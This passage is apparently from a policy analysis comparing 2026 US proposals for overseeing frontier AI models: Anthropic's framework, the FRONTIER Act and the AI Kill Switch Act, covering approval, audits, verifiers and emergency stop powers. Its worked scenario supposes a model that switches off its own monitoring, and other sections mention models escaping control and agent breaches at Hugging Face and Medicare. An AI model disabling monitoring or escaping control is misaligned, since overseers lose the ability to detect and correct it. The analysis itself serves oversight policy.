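
Anthropic also suggests several safeguards against abuse. The agency might have to sue instead of issuing orders, with emergency restrictions that expire unless a court upholds them. It would have to treat equally capable models alike. It might also be barred from acting on its own assessment of risk. This last safeguard would stop an official from inventing a danger to punish a critic, but it would also prevent an official with classified evidence of a real danger from acting unless the developer or its evaluator agreed.

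Combining approval and audit would also make the evaluator's opinion much more valuable to the developer, which could encourage *evaluator shopping*, or choosing whichever evaluator asks for least and judges most kindly. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on such things as the rigour of their published reasoning, and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Random assignment was part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat report more honestly. It would be better to assign evaluators randomly in every case, because nobody knows which cases are high-stakes before they are examined.

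By November Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other federal agency could suspend one.

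If that summary is complete, a missing report or a rushed evaluation would no longer be grounds for a ban, and the plan would lose its most practical part. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the change after what happened to Fable 5. The draft is early and private, and may change.

### The bills in Congress

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment. It would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The developers would also have to publish their risk assessments before releasing a new model. These duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft would also give CAISI $100 million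 a year, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

In July the same two members introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would add a power to stop a model. Its strictest duties would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", or verifier, to assess its safety continuously, including its internal use of models. The verifier would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. If it learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell them. This would shorten the review lag considerably.

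The verifier has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is very hard. One verifier might give a model credit for the medicines it could help discover, while another might think those benefits are too speculative to count.

The developer would also choose its verifier, rather than being assigned one at random. The department could revoke the licence of a verifier that passed unsafe models, but injured people could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this scheme and therefore has a stake in it, expects competition to improve the verifiers' methods. Competition could equally reward the verifier that demands the least of its clients.

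The bill's emergency power is broader than anything in OpenAI's blueprint. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophe much as the state laws do. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order and what would end it. The developer could demand a hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court.

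These rules might not have brought Fable 5 back sooner. It was offline for 18 days, within the 45-day limit, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order. But Anthropic would have received a stated reason for the order and a chance to fix the problem, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. The secretary would also have had to show signs of an imminent catastrophe, which would have been difficult if Anthropic was right that its small Haiku model could write the same exploit.

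The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave another reason, such as keeping technology from China, could still argue that the export rules applied.

The bill counts any "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would be more likely than the state laws to cover the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. But it initially applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and although officials can raise that threshold, they can't lower it as training becomes more efficient.

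The AI Kill Switch Act would require neither approval before release nor regular audits. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026), developers would have to be able to shut down their most expensive models. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown or a milder step, but only after deciding that an incident had occurred. Ignoring an order could cost a developer $20 million a day. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stand if the secretary didn't answer within five days.

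The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face attack, which began in a hacking test, didn't count. The Medicare breach would be harder to exclude, because that agent was doing ordinary research.

| Proposal | Check before release | Scheduled check | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Government evaluation, which lapses if late | Yearly compliance audit and periodic technical assessments | None |
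| Anthropic's June framework | None by government; system card at general release | Risk report and outside review every six months | Optional, on four listed grounds, possibly only through a court |
| FRONTIER Act | None by government; report published by the time of release | Yearly audit; for the largest developers, a verifier's report every six months | Commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
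| AI Kill Switch Act | None | None | Homeland security secretary, after an incident |

None of these proposals has become law. LegiScan lists the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in committee, and bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Senate negotiators discussed government auditors and a role for courts in blocking unsafe models (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026), but the talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

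According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control Congress from January, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That improves the chances of a bill, but President Trump has said that existing powers are enough, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto without Republican votes.

### How the checks could help each other

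A release review depends on evidence that the developer mostly produces itself. The reviewers may not know whether the developer's staff tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, discarded unfavorable results or tested a different version from the one being released. An auditor can examine this between launches, when there is more time. The reviewers could then spend their few weeks on what is new about the model.

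A developer with a good audit record could also earn a shorter review. The law should limit this to models only slightly more capable than the last one examined, because a good record is weak evidence that a new ability is safe. Boeing had built airliners for decades before the 737 MAX, whose new flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

A bad audit finding could suspend the developer's right to release new models. If auditors found that a company had deleted logs or refused them access, the company would have to fix the problem before launching its next model. That would give an audit far more force than a small fine would. The ban on further deployments in Anthropic's June framework would work this way.

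The FRONTIER Act has no such step between a report and an emergency. If a verifier finds a serious weakness that isn't about to cause a catastrophe, the company must explain within 14 days what it will do, but the bill leaves the deadline for fixing the problem to later regulations. Fathom wants officials to be able to act earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, considers it a strength that the department would intervene only when catastrophe is imminent. Fathom has the better argument, provided the earlier powers are mild, because a company that has ignored its verifier for three months shouldn't be free to launch a more capable model.

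### One dangerous model under each design

Suppose a developer gives its staff access to a model on 1 March and plans to sell it from 1 May. The model has two faults. It can write working attacks on hospital software, and on very long jobs it sometimes switches off the monitoring. An approver would receive the model on 1 April, and auditors, who visit every quarter, would start their next visit the same day. The auditors publish their findings two months later, but warn the company and the regulator about urgent problems immediately.

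| Design | Attacks on hospitals | Switching off monitoring | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval alone | Tests probably find them in April, before the sale | Short tests probably miss it | The regulator can refuse the release, but staff go on using the model |
| Audit alone | Auditors may find them in April if they test for them; the public report comes on 1 June, a month after the sale | Auditors may find it in the logs in April | The company; the regulator only if a rule has been broken |
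| Both | Approvers probably find them in April | Auditors may find it in April and tell the approvers | The regulator can refuse the release, and can stop internal use if the law says so |

None of these designs protects anyone in March. That would require an outsider already at the developer, or a law requiring a check when the model is first used internally. Whether the audit happens before the launch also depends on luck. If the last visit had started in February, the next would start in May, after the launch.

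Which design works best depends on small details of the story. If the developer never sold the model, nobody would examine it under approval alone. If the developer published the weights on 1 May, an audit report in June would come too late for anyone to recall them.

The proposals would handle the original case differently. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would probably report the hospital attacks in April, but the developer could launch anyway. Under Anthropic's June framework, the developer would publish a system card at launch, but the outside review might be months away, and the agency might then have to go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier already at work could notice the disabled monitoring in March. If it judged a catastrophe imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could stop internal use. But the bill doesn't require a government test before the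 sale, so the hospital attacks might be missed. The Kill Switch Act would let officials act on the disabled monitoring once they knew of it, but the company would have up to 15 days to report it.

Using both checks also raises the chance of catching a fault, though perhaps by less than expected. If each check has a 50% chance of catching a fault and they fail independently, both will miss it only 25% of the time. But if both rely on the same tests and logs, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the second check may add almost nothing. The auditors should therefore do different work from the approvers.

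### Would it cost twice as much?

One objection to combining approval and audit is that developers would have to pay for both. On the earlier figures for five developers, reviewing 30 releases a year would take 900 days of work and half-yearly audits would take 770, or 1,670 in total. If good audit records allowed seven-day reviews for 20 of the 30 releases, the reviews would take 440 days and the total would fall to 1,210. That is 28% less than running the two systems separately, but still more than running either alone.

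Delay costs developers more than auditors' fees do. If a week's delay costs $50 million, as in the earlier illustration, cutting 23 days from each of 20 reviews would save about $3.3 billion a year. Ten audits at a few million dollars each would cost tens of millions, so the combination could be much cheaper for developers than a full review of every release. The shortage of qualified people is a better objection, because more money can't fix it quickly. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be quicker to set up than a private industry of certified ones, and easier to keep independent.

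### Who is responsible?

When two bodies check the same developer, each can assume that the other has looked for a problem. The FRONTIER Act creates this risk for the largest developers, which would have an auditor to check whether they follow their safety framework and a verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. If a filter had been off for months, the verifier might expect the auditor to notice, while the auditor might consider it a technical matter for the verifier.

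A law can reduce the confusion by giving each decision to one named person. The auditor would sign for the facts about the company, and an official would sign for the release and list the audit findings they relied on. After a disaster, investigators could see who had been wrong about what. The official might still blame a favourable audit, so the law should make clear that the official is responsible for the decision and that the audit is only evidence for it.

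### What happens if the review is late?

OpenAI's deadline addresses a reasonable fear that an understaffed office could hold up a product indefinitely. But as Khan points out, it makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest. Two teams, each taking 30 days per review, could finish about 24 reviews a year. With 30 launches a year, at least six models, or one in five, would go on sale without a completed evaluation.

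Developers could make this worse by launching at busy times or answering questions slowly. The blueprint lets them go ahead if CAISI is late because of staffing, hardware or "other constraints", which could include delays that the developer caused. A better rule would pause the deadline while reviewers are waiting for something from the developer. Khan proposes a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. The default could also depend on the model. If the review is late, a small update could go ahead, while a model far more capable than its predecessor would wait until the end of a short, fixed extension.

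OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that hadn't had a recognised safety evaluation. A model that launched without a completed evaluation because CAISI ran out of time might therefore be on sale to the public but not to the government, which would give its developer some reason to help the reviewers finish.

### Can the government stop internal use?

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, doubts that a power to block models would cover their use inside the company. That depends on the wording. OpenAI's blueprint contains no blocking power. Anthropic's June framework would let an agency ban the "deployment" of further models, and elsewhere it refers to models that a developer "deploys internally". An agency could therefore argue that the ban covers internal use too, though the developer would surely disagree.

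The FRONTIER Act avoids the argument by naming internal use. Its orders would also normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid an order by slightly changing the model. In September, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment, which could catch a problem before an emergency order was necessary.

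Even a clearly worded ban on internal use would need auditors to enforce it. Customers notice when a product disappears, but only someone with access to the company's systems can tell whether staff have stopped using a model. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to check compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
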